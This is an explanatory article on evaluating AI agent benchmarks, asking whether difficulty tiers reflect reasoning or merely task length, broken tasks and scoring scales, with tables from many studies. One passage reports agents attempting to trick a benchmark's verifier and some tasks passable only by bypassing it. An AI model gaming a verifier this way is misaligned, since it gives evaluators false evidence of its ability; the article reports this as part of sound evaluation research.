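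Models sometimes pass broken tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included details about it from the software's release notes. A model trained on a project's code or documentation may therefore lose less accuracy on a flawed tier than a model that wasn't.

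A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in another programming benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. An automated process with human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and human reviewers found 249. Yet the best models pass 80.3% of the benchmark, so they must pass at least a third of the broken tasks. This may be partly because some flaws make tasks easier. Tests that check too little of what a task asks for can accept an incomplete solution, and the reviewers found this flaw in 9.4% of the tasks. Flawed tests can therefore hide a real drop in accuracy between tiers, as well as create a false one.

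A tier in which every model scores zero is even harder to interpret. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined 125 command-line tasks that no agent had passed in an ordinary run. The benchmark's archive already held runs of authors' reference solutions, submissions of empty solutions and attempts by agents to trick the verifier. The researchers used these records to sort the tasks:

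| Result of the checks | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Reference solution passed, and the checks found no disqualifying fault | 78 |
| Reference solution failed | 14 |
| Technical failures caused at least half of the failed attempts | 8 |
| Agents could pass, but only by bypassing the verifier | 4 |
| Too little evidence that a solution was possible | 21 |

On one task in the technical-failure group, all 18 attempts ended before the agent had done any substantial work. The 78 tasks that passed the checks may also have problems. The researchers had more than one recorded run of the reference solution for only 25 of them, and a verifier that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct solutions.

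Designers can use the same checks on every tier. In the running benchmark, a short program could look up the six records for each hard task, calculate the date and submit it. Any task whose evaluator rejects this program's answer needs repair. Designers should also report how many tasks they removed from each tier. Another way to find suspect tasks is to predict each task's difficulty in advance and inspect those that turn out much harder than expected. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) describes this method and links such surprises to impossible tasks and faulty evaluators.

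### Floors and ceilings

A model that fails nearly every easy task can show only a small drop in accuracy on harder ones. A model that passes nearly every task in both tiers will also show a small drop. Comparing odds instead of accuracies helps in both cases. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), where p is accuracy, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Falling from 99% to 98% roughly halves the odds, and so does falling from 50% to 33%, although the first drop is one percentage point and the second is 17.

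*InteractBench* tasks require a program to find hidden information using a limited number of queries. Experts assigned the difficulty tiers from the problem statement and the expected complexity of the solution, and consulted contest statistics where they existed.

| | Easier tier (%) | Harder tier (%) | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, easy to medium | 80.3 | 51.2 | 29.1 | 1.36 |
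| Qwen3-14B, easy to medium | 14.7 | 4.0 | 10.7 | 1.42 |
| Running benchmark, easy to medium | 81 | 66 | 15 | 0.79 |
| Running benchmark, medium to hard | 66 | 48 | 18 | 0.74 |

Measured in percentage points, the move to medium problems seems to lower Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy almost three times as much as Qwen3-14B's. In log-odds, the two drops are nearly equal, and each model's odds of success fall to about a quarter of their earlier value. In the running benchmark, the second gap is larger than the first in percentage points but slightly smaller in log-odds. Its designers should not claim that the counterfactual questions add more difficulty than the chains do, because the answer depends on the scale.

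The number of attempts also changes the gaps between tiers. When Li and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed, the gap between easy and medium shrank from 29 to 25 points for Gemini 3 Pro, which was approaching the maximum on easy problems. For Qwen3-14B, it grew from 11 to 16 points, because the extra attempts raised its easy score well above zero.

Log-odds cannot help once a score reaches zero. Four of the 16 model configurations in *InteractBench* solved no hard problems, so their results cannot show whether the hard tier is slightly or far beyond them. Scores just above zero are also unreliable. GPT-4.1 scored 0.3% on hard problems, or about two passing programs out of roughly 700, and one more or one fewer would change its log-odds considerably. A fair comparison of tiers needs at least some models whose scores are well away from 0% and 100%.

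### Benchmarks without the expected drop

As with GPT-4o on *mSCoRe*, accuracy does not always fall as the labels predict. In at least one benchmark, counterfactual questions were the easiest type. Pall used the number of reasoning steps to label 160 questions easy, 182 medium and 64 hard, but these labels predicted measured difficulty for only three of the twelve models. One possible reason is the answer format. Hard questions often involve several regulations, as do questions asking whether two passages contradict each other, and a model can answer these contradiction questions correctly half the time by guessing.

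*PublicAgent* (2025), which tests language models on analyzing public data, had people assign difficulty according to how complex each analysis seemed. None of the five models had scores that fell both from easy to medium and from medium to hard. GPT OSS 120B scored 8.1 on easy questions and 8.2 on both medium and hard ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored 4.5 on easy, 5.3 on medium and 3.9 on hard. Four of the five models did worse on hard questions than on easy ones, so the hard label may be somewhat informative even though the distinction between easy and medium does not seem to be.

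The largest example comes from Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LoCoBench-Agent*, who tested six models on 8,000 software engineering scenarios. The four tiers depend largely on context size, meaning how much text the project contains. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the stated range runs from 10,000–100,000 tokens in the Easy tier to 500,000–1 million in the Expert tier. Qiu and colleagues report two overall scores and give separate results by tier for two of their components:

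| Measure | Models that rose from Easy to Expert | Models that fell | Models that fell at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, an average of five measures | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Efficiency, an average of four measures | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Execution success | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory retention | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Most scores change very little from tier to tier. Comprehension stays between 0.71 and 0.75 for every model and tier. The largest change is in Claude Sonnet 4's execution success, which rises from 0.743 to 0.843. Memory retention comes closest to the expected decline, but no model's score falls by as much as 0.02.

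None of these measures is the share of tasks solved, so task success could drop without the drop appearing in these scores. Execution success, for instance, is the share of available tools that the agent used multiplied by the share of its tool calls that worked. An agent exploring a large project may try more kinds of tools and so score higher, whether or not it completes the task. Memory retention measures whether the agent refers correctly to earlier parts of the conversation and stays on topic.

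The tiers may also add less difficulty than their names imply. By default, the agent starts with only a short project description and the project's file names, then searches for whatever else it needs, so a larger project does not necessarily require it to read more. Qiu and colleagues suggest that large projects may even be easier to understand because they have better documentation and clearer divisions between their parts.

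The labels may not follow project size closely either. One sample Expert scenario uses a project with 11 files, the fewest in the benchmark. The largest project has about 41,000 lines of code, or roughly 410,000 tokens at ten tokens per line, which is below the stated Expert range. Designers who see flat scores should check the labels this way before concluding that models perform equally well on every tier.

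### What a real drop establishes

If accuracy falls from tier to tier by more than chance would produce, and guessing and broken tasks do not explain the drop, designers can say that their labels order the tasks by difficulty for the models they tested. This ordering helps people choose tasks for a similar model or find room for improvement.

The stronger claim, that the tiers measure reasoning complexity, normally requires accuracy to fall from tier to tier. If a harder tier needs more reasoning and is otherwise equally demanding, any model that sometimes fails at the added reasoning should score lower on it. But if the harder tier is easier in some other way, for example because it uses a large, well-documented project, the two effects can cancel out. A flat result then does not show that the tiers require equal reasoning.

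A drop in accuracy from tier to tier does not show that reasoning caused it. All 16 configurations in *InteractBench* do worse at each successive tier, but wrong answers account for only 42% to 73% of their failures. The other failures come from programs that did not compile, broke the rules for exchanging messages, asked too many questions or ran out of time. A tier's accuracy does not separate these failures from wrong answers. Some of them may also come from poor reasoning, since a badly planned search uses too many questions, but others come from small programming mistakes.

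In the running example, the designers can conclude that this model fails more often on medium tasks than on easy ones, and more often still on hard tasks. But the harder tasks also require more interactions, and a small chance of error at each interaction could alone produce the trend test's z of −4.9.

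## Task length and interaction counts as rival explanations

A simple formula shows how large a drop between tiers the extra interactions can cause, even when no single step is harder.

### How errors compound

An agent's per-step success rate, p, is the chance that it gets one interaction right, given that the earlier ones were right. If a task needs n interactions and a single mistake ruins it, the agent has to get the first one right, then the second, and so on:

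accuracy = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

The table applies the formula to the running benchmark. Its last column shows what the same accuracies would imply if every tier had needed four interactions.

| Tier | Required length | Accuracy predicted by p = 0.9 | Observed accuracy | Implied p if every task needed 4 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 0.9² = 81% | 81% | 0.95 |
| Medium | 4 | 0.9⁴ = 66% | 66% | 0.90 |
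| Hard | 7 | 0.9⁷ = 48% | 48% | 0.83 |

A single per-step success rate reproduces all three accuracies, so the results would be the same if each step of a counterfactual question were no harder for the agent than a step of an order lookup.

If the tasks are instead all four interactions long, a drop from 81% to 48% means the per-step success rate fell from 0.95 to 0.83, so the steps themselves must be harder. But the designers still wouldn't know why, because the steps might need more reasoning, or they might involve longer records, similar warehouse names or a stricter verifier.

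The good fit at p = 0.9 doesn't prove that the counterfactual reasoning caused no failures. With 100 hard tasks, the 95% interval around 48% runs from about 38% to 58%. Even if the agent also failed the counterfactual part in a fifth of the tasks, its expected accuracy would be 0.48 × 0.8, or 38%, which is just within that interval.

Length and reasoning also overlap, because each lookup in a chain is a reasoning hop, and a failed step could be a bad inference or a mistyped order number. The agent may therefore be reasoning even if the length explanation is right, but the harder tiers may only demand more steps of the same kind. Accuracy scores alone cannot rule that out.

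### Whether real agents fail this way

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, whatever came before it, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Immediate repairs would only change the value of p, so accuracy would still fall exponentially with the number of steps, but more slowly. Suppose an agent gets 90% of steps right, notices half of its mistakes and retries those steps once. Its effective rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945, and its accuracy at 2, 4 and 7 steps is 89%, 80% and 67%.

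Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time, using data from METR. This research organisation had tested agents on 170 tasks, many in software engineering, and measured each task's length by how long people took. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Doubling a task's length then squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

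One check used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks. A constant hazard rate predicts an 80% success rate on tasks of about 19 minutes, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data. The fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents of the time rarely recovered from mistakes.

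Compounding also describes many results measured in steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared how well a geometric decline (the pⁿ formula), a straight line and a threshold fitted the results for 36 combinations of model and task. The geometric decline fitted best in 28. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply. The kind of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the choice of model, so tasks of equal length can have different per-step success rates.

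In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. For every model tested, a more flexible curve had shown success falling more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

But a mixture of easy and difficult tasks can produce the same curve, as Ord pointed out in 2025. Suppose half the tasks have a per-step success rate of 0.99 and half have 0.80. At 10 steps, average accuracy is 51%. If all tasks had the same rate, accuracy at 20 steps would be 0.51², or 26%, but in this mixture it is 41%. Each task's risk of failure per step stays constant, but the average falls more slowly after step 10 because nearly all the difficult tasks have failed by then.

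Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any curve of the type METR fits that is shallow enough to suggest a falling risk of failure is also consistent with a constant or rising risk within each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information, but only if the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one.

Zhao tested that condition with arithmetic chains. Qwen3-8B received a starting number and two lists, and at each step had to multiply the current value by a number from one list and add a number from the other. The 24-step version of each problem was identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. The model attempted each version of 100 problems eight times, and got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Three more sets of problems, one with a different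 model, gave the same kind of result.

The extra loss seems to come mostly from the longer lists. In a follow-up experiment, lengthening the lists while still asking for only 24 values lowered success by 11.5 percentage points, although it added 144 tokens to the prompt. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct value, its error rate returned to roughly that of a short task. The model did these calculations in writing, without tools, so agents that search or browse may behave differently.

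Length can therefore lower the per-step rate as well as increase the number of steps. In the running benchmark, the agent might make more mistakes in its first three lookups on a hard task than in all three on a medium task, just because the hard question is longer. So a lower implied p in a longer tier is not evidence of harder reasoning. The designers could check for this effect by logging whether the agent has the correct record after its third lookup, which final accuracy doesn't measure.

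Errors can also cause more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, leaving them only to look up numbers and keep a running total. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. The researchers then edited the earlier turns to contain different shares of wrong answers. The more errors a model saw in its own history, the more it made in later turns. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. Where final success depends on every step, errors after the first don't lower accuracy further, but they make recovery less likely.

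In *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), accuracy falls less than compounding predicts. The benchmark counts turns from a reference solution. Tool calls that can run in parallel share a turn, and a call that needs an earlier result starts a new one, so the number of turns is one measure of required length. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 82.3% of one-turn scenarios. If it had the same success rate on every turn, it would score about 26% on seven-turn scenarios, but it scored 51.2%.

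Some failures, such as a poorly written final answer, probably have nothing to do with the number of turns. If about 11% of scenarios failed for such reasons and each turn succeeded 92% of the time, the formula would give both scores. Two scores are too few to test that explanation. Also, most scenarios have one to three turns, so the score at seven turns comes from relatively few scenarios.

Naik and colleagues attribute the decline to difficulty with long-horizon planning, but their classification of failures only partly supports this. Tool calls in the wrong order make up about 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's failures, while missing calls make up nearly half. Leaving out a call can be a planning mistake, but longer scenarios also have more calls to leave out. The score also falls from 78.2 with one available tool to 62.3 with seven, and scenarios with many turns may tend to offer more tools.

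### Tower of Hanoi and the dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about length and reasoning began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one, Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on large ones. The paper presented this collapse as a limit on the models' ability to reason about complex problems.

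The number of disks is a poor measure of reasoning complexity, because n disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Each added disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, while the rule for choosing the next move stays the same. An agent that gets 99.9% of moves right would produce something like a collapse:

| Disks | Moves required | Accuracy if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
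| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with the model Claude Opus, argued that the test made models write out every move, so they ran into limits on output length. Some outputs included a note that the list was being cut short. When asked instead for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, models wrote a correct one. The paper also showed that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules in a boat for three. Models had received zero for failing to solve these versions.

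Lawsen later said that the comment had started as a joke and contained errors, but the River Crossing objection was correct. The output limit was a weaker explanation for Tower of Hanoi. Models failed on puzzles whose full solutions would have fitted within the limit, and they began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed. Giving them the solution method in the prompt barely helped. Writing the program was also a different test, since it is a standard textbook exercise that models have probably seen many times.

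Two of the Apple team's results also suggest that length isn't the whole explanation. Models sometimes made their first mistake earlier in a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle than in a smaller one, which a constant error rate doesn't predict. And Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed a solvable River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The team suggested that the model had seen fewer examples of that puzzle in training.

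Later tests supported parts of both positions. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, let models solve Tower of Hanoi in stages, which reduced the output needed at once. The models still began to struggle at around eight disks, but they succeeded on solvable River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, then solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave the model the rule for choosing moves, asked for one move at a time and used repeated votes to catch mistakes. Lowering the error rate per move was enough to remove the collapse, even though the reasoning for each move was unchanged. This shows that the number of disks is a misleading measure of reasoning, but not that a single model could have planned the solution without that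 help.

### Required length and realised count

The formula uses required length, which designers can work out before running a model. Many papers instead report the realised count, the number of interactions an agent actually used. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

Their paper opens with an extreme case. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking up Turner's account, sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. Counting interactions would make this task look very long, although the difficult part was finding the right person.

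Wang and colleagues used an AI model to identify the mistake that began each of 95 failed runs. The median mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, later evidence contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Much of a failed run's length can therefore come after the mistake, so a high interaction count may result from failure rather than cause it.

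Other agents fail quickly and have low interaction counts because they give up after one error message or guess an answer without searching. If some agents retry and others give up, the average count may rise, fall or stay the same as tasks get harder.

Limits on the number of interactions also distort the count. If a benchmark stops every run at 10 interactions, a task that would have taken 11 and a task that would have taken 50 both count as 10. Raising the limit can increase the average count without changing the tasks.

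Leaving out the failed runs creates a different problem, because it can make a harder tier appear to need fewer interactions. Suppose half the tasks in a tier have clear records, and the agent uses four interactions on each and solves 90% of them. The other half have confusing records, and the agent uses ten interactions on each and solves 30%. The average is seven interactions over all runs but only 5.5 over solved runs. If the confusing tasks became too hard for the agent to solve any, the average over solved runs would fall to four.

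The tools determine what counts as one interaction. In the running benchmark, the search tool returns one record per query, so reading six records takes six interactions. If the tool accepted a list of queries, an agent could combine some of them. An agent that writes programs could put the whole search into one action. The agent would make the same inferences in far fewer interactions.

Models also differ in how many interactions they need for a task and in how they fail. In *AgentCompass*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's abnormal runs mostly involved repeated tool calls, which raise the interaction count, while those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly involved empty outputs. Changing the scaffold also raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on one set of programming tasks from 44% to 63%. If two models use different numbers of interactions in the same tier, the tier's demands cannot explain the difference.

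### Why adjusting for the realised count can mislead

A designer might try to remove the effect of length with a regression that compares accuracy across tiers among runs with the same number of interactions. This can hide a real difference between tiers. Suppose two tiers have the same required length, but the reasoning confuses the agent in 50% of runs in the harder tier and 20% in the easier one. In either tier, the agent finishes in five interactions and succeeds 90% of the time when it is not confused, but takes 12 interactions and succeeds 20% of the time when it is.

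Accuracy is 76% in the easier tier and 55% in the harder one. But in both tiers, accuracy is 90% among runs with five interactions and 20% among runs with 12. A regression that adjusts for interaction count would show no effect of tier, even though the harder reasoning caused the entire drop. The extra interactions were part of how the harder reasoning led to failure, so adjusting for them removes the effect the designer wanted to measure.

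The same adjustment can create a difference between equally difficult tiers. Suppose confusion affects 30% of runs in each tier and adds four interactions, with the same success rates as before. Suppose also that tasks in the long tier need four extra page turns, which the agent always gets right.

| Interactions used | Accuracy, short tier | Accuracy, long tier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | No runs |
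| 8 | 20% | 90% |
| 12 | No runs | 20% |
| All runs | 69% | 69% |

Among runs with eight interactions, the long tier seems 70 points easier, but this compares confused runs on short tasks with smooth runs on long ones.

Required length avoids both problems, because nothing the agent does can change it. But in the running benchmark, all tasks in a tier have the same required length, so no regression can separate the effects of tier and length. To separate them, the designers would need tasks of the same required length in different tiers.

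### Calls and unfinished runs in GraphDancer

These problems arise in a benchmark of questions about linked records. *GraphDancer* (Bai, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained two models, with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters, to search records such as academic papers and products. Each model can find a record by name, read one of its fields, list the records linked to it or count them. It can make one of these calls per round, for at most ten rounds.

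The tiers depend on the operation needed to build the answer:

| Tier | Operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Read or count what is attached to one record | Who wrote the ResNet paper? |
| Medium | Combine several records or conditions | Who wrote both ResNet and MAE? |
| Hard | Rank or summarise a set of records | At which venue did two researchers publish together most often? |

These are better definitions of reasoning demand than a count of calls, since they describe what the agent has to do with the information. But the labels are approximate. For the domains used in training, the procedure searched each question template for cues such as "both" or "most" and defaulted to Medium if it found none. For the other domains, a language model classified the questions and a review followed.

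The number of calls does not follow the tiers consistently. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the wording of the answers matches that of the stored ones. Each is an average across all domains, weighted by the number of questions in each domain.

| Model and tier | Score | Average calls | Unfinished after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Easy | 72 | 2.9 | 3% |
| 3B, Medium | 24 | 6.4 | 25% |
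| 3B, Hard | 32 | 5.5 | 13% |
| 14B, Easy | 82 | 2.6 | 4% |
| 14B, Medium | 47 | 6.0 | 29% |
| 14B, Hard | 36 | 6.4 | 41% |

The smaller model makes more calls on Medium questions than on Hard ones, and the larger model does the reverse. Both answered the same questions with the same tools, so the questions' required lengths cannot explain the reversal. Each model scores lower and leaves more runs unfinished on the tier where it makes more calls. Call counts seem to follow each model's failures at least as closely as they follow the tiers.

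The ten-round limit accounts for much of this pattern. If each unfinished run made about ten calls, the larger model's finished runs averaged about 4.3 calls on Medium questions and 4.0 on Hard ones. Its higher overall average on Hard questions would then come entirely from the runs that reached the limit. The averages for finished runs are also biased, since they probably leave out many of the most difficult questions.

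The limit may make some Hard questions impossible. To find where two researchers published together most often, an agent might have to look up the venue of each joint paper. With one call per round, a dozen papers would exceed the limit, and the agent would fail because of the number of lookups, however well it could rank the results.

Other Hard questions are short. One asks for the usual price of items often bought together with a particular phone battery. It is in the Hard tier because its template calls for a summary of several prices, but this battery has only one linked item. The smaller GraphDancer model solved it in three calls, which found the battery, the linked item and that item's price. A version of the same model trained without the easy-to-hard schedule made only one call, because it stopped and answered "Not possible to determine" after a wrongly formatted call returned an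 error.

Some of the differences between tiers also come from the mix of subjects. The smaller model's scores fall in the expected order on questions from the two domains used in training (73, 39, 28), but not on literature questions (64, 2, 41). In the searches Bai and colleagues analysed, no agent retrieved the stored answer to any of the ten Medium questions about products, which is a reason to check those questions before drawing conclusions about the tier.

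### What the length of written reasoning tracks

Designers might also use the length of a model's written reasoning as a sign of how much reasoning a task requires. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, tested this with ten kinds of task that they could describe exactly as a set of possible states and a sequence of moves between them. For example, deciding whether the string 00110 contains an even number of 1s requires two states, "even" and "odd", and a run length of five, because the solver makes one move for each digit.

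For each model and task, the researchers found the amount of written reasoning at which accuracy was highest. Averaged over 11 models, this amount had a correlation of 0.80 with run length but only 0.23 with the number of states. The correlation with the number of states ranged from −0.88 to 0.84 across models.

A task that needs longer reasoning may have more steps to keep track of without having more possibilities to distinguish, which is another part of reasoning complexity. A designer who replaces interaction counts with reasoning length could therefore end up measuring task length again. The average amount a model writes is an even less direct measure, because Lee and colleagues found that accuracy falls when a model writes more than the best length, perhaps because it is backtracking or failing to make progress.

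The relation can also disappear on unfamiliar tasks. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each example included the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so the researchers could compare the length of the model's written search with the number of operations A* needed. The two were fairly close on new mazes of the same type but unrelated on mazes from a very different generator.

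The model also did badly on grids with no walls, where the solver only has to walk to the goal. It produced a valid route for 5 of 100 grids, and on some of the easiest it kept generating text until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a trace depends more on how similar the problem is to the training data than on how much computation the problem needs. Their model had about 380 million parameters and was trained only on mazes, so the result may not apply to general language models. But it shows that long traces can come from unfamiliarity alone.

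### Why longer mazes don't isolate reasoning

Mazes seem well suited to measuring complexity because designers can calculate the shortest path exactly. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Zhu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides mazes and five other kinds of visual puzzle into three tiers by the length of the best solution, and describes the harder tiers as having greater reasoning complexity. The model Qwen3.5-9B solved 90.0% of easy mazes, 33.3% of medium ones and 6.0% of hard ones when a grid and coordinates were drawn on the picture.

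By the compounding formula, if the success rate per move stayed the same, path length alone could explain these scores only if medium mazes had paths roughly 10 times as long as easy ones, and hard mazes roughly 27 times as long. If the real ratios are smaller, either individual moves became less reliable or something else went wrong. The estimate is imprecise because the easy scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only 20 mazes. If the true easy accuracy were 80%, medium paths would need to be only about five times as long.

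Even a lower success rate per move would not identify the cause. A longer path usually passes more junctions, makes more turns and runs past more dead ends. A study that found all of these rising with path length would confirm that the harder mazes are more complicated, but it could not separate the features' effects because they change together.

Suppose every maze has one junction for every five squares of its path. One agent makes a mistake on 1% of squares, perhaps by misreading the picture, but has no trouble choosing a direction. Another never misreads a square but chooses the wrong direction at 5% of junctions.

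| Path | Junctions | Agent that misreads squares | Agent that chooses wrongly at junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 squares | 2 | 0.99¹⁰ = 90% | 0.95² = 90% |
| 40 squares | 8 | 0.99⁴⁰ = 67% | 0.95⁸ = 66% |

The two agents have almost identical scores, although only one of them has trouble with decisions. To tell the agents apart, the designers would need some long paths with few junctions and some short paths with many, not more mazes of the same kind. On a 40-square corridor with two junctions, the first agent would still score 67%, but the second would score 90%.

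## Experiments that vary length and reasoning separately

Designers can vary length and reasoning separately in other agent tasks, as they can in mazes. The most informative design is factorial, with tasks that combine each level of length with each level of reasoning.

### Crossing length with reasoning

The benchmark in the running example has short factual tasks in its medium tier and long counterfactual tasks in its hard tier. To vary length and reasoning separately, its designers would also need long factual tasks and short counterfactual ones.

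A long factual question might concern the warehouse nearest to order 1182's customer and ask how many days that warehouse's carrier takes to reach the customer's region. The agent reads the same six records as in the hard task and submits a number of days. A short counterfactual question might ask whether the order would have arrived on time if a named carrier had taken it to a named region. The agent needs only the order, carrier and route records, so the required length is 4.

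The table shows what percentage of tasks the model would solve under three explanations of the drop from 66% to 48%.

| Cause of the drop | Factual, length 4 | Factual, length 7 | Counterfactual, length 4 | Counterfactual, length 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 66 | 48 | 66 | 48 |
| Counterfactual reasoning alone | 66 | 66 | 48 | 48 |
| Both, in equal proportion | 66 | 56 | 56 | 48 |

The original benchmark covers only the outer two columns, where every explanation predicts the same results. The designers could use results for the inner two columns to tell which explanation fits.

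With enough tasks, the design can also show how the reasoning causes failures. Suppose the factual tasks follow the compounding formula with a per-step success rate of 0.9, and the short counterfactual tasks score 52%. If a counterfactual question adds a one-time 20% chance of failure, the long counterfactual tasks should score about 38%. If it instead lowers the success rate of every step to 0.85, they should score about 32%. Telling these results apart would take several hundred tasks.

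### AgentCE-Bench: slots and decoys

*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) crossed two factors in planning tasks such as filling in a weekly course schedule. Each task is a grid of 35 cells, some of them empty. For each empty cell, or hidden slot, the agent chooses from 25 candidates. Many wrong candidates break a rule for that slot, such as a price limit. Others are decoys, which satisfy the slot's own rule but make the grid break a global limit, such as the total cost.

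The number of hidden slots is meant to set the length of a task, and the number of decoys is meant to set how much the agent must check against the whole grid. The benchmark uses six slot counts, from 1 to 21, and nine decoy counts, from 0 to 25. Each combination has one task in each of six subject areas, for a total of 324 tasks.

Yang and colleagues checked the two settings with three Qwen3.5 models. In one run they increased the number of slots without any decoys, and the number of steps rose roughly in proportion. In the other they kept 15 slots and added decoys, and all three models' scores fell.

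They describe the two settings as orthogonal, meaning that each can change without affecting the other. To support this, they would also need to show that tasks don't get longer as decoys increase, but they plot steps only against slots. Decoys could well add steps, because an agent that could otherwise fill each slot by following that slot's rule may have to look up items already in the grid to work out the totals. A grid with 15 hidden slots has 20 such items. A scripted solver could settle this by finding the fewest queries that rule out every decoy at each setting.

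The same number of decoys also has different effects at different lengths, because all the slots in a task share the decoys. In a task with one slot, ten decoys leave 11 candidates that pass the slot's rule. If ten decoys are spread evenly over five slots, each slot has three such candidates, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Adding slots can therefore add global checking even when the number of decoys stays the same. Tasks without decoys best isolate the effect of length, since local rules are enough to solve them.

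Each combination of slots and decoys has only six tasks, so one success or failure changes its score by 17 percentage points. Pooling the tasks for each decoy setting helps by giving 36 per setting, but for a model that scores around 50%, the 95% interval for the difference between two decoy settings is still about plus or minus 23 points. A trend across all nine settings is more reliable than any single comparison.

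Yang and colleagues report that the stronger models' scores fall as either setting increases. The number of steps depends heavily on the model, even though all 13 models attempted the same tasks:

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.1 | 144.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46.0 | 134.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 46.9 | 190.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 57.1 | 453.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.7 | 175.4 |
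| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.9 | 233.5 |

Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-4.7 scored nearly the same, but GLM-4.7 took 42% more steps, which is another reason not to use average steps as a measure of the tasks.

### Matching tasks on length

Writing tasks for every combination can take a lot of work. It takes less work to compare two kinds of task that need about the same number of actions. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) does this with 50 mazes from the MultiNet v2.0 benchmark.

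The agent sees each maze from above and chooses one action at a time, such as turning, moving forward, picking something up or toggling something. The task specifies where it has to go but not what the objects do. To open a door, the agent must stand on a key, pick it up and then toggle the door from the next cell. To open a gate, it must stand on a switch and toggle it. Not counting movement, a gate takes one action fewer than a door. A search program calculates each maze's required length exactly.

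Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B each attempted every maze once. They solved the maze in only 6 of 150 runs, and in none of the 105 runs on mazes with switches. Across all runs, they opened 15 doors and flipped two switches. These counts depend partly on which doors and switches the agents reached, but in 38 runs an agent stood on a working switch, where a single toggle would have opened the gate.

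The contrast is clearer in two newer models. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the 15 mazes without switches and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, but neither solved any of the 35 with switches. Length cannot be the main reason they failed, because both solved some switchless mazes that needed at least 77 actions.

Their mistakes suggest that they applied familiar rules to an unfamiliar object. GPT-6 Astra tried to pick up switches 63 times and aimed all 66 of its ineffective toggles at gates, as if the gates were doors. Claude Opus 5.5 made the same kinds of mistake. To succeed, an agent would have had to notice that these actions did nothing and try something else.

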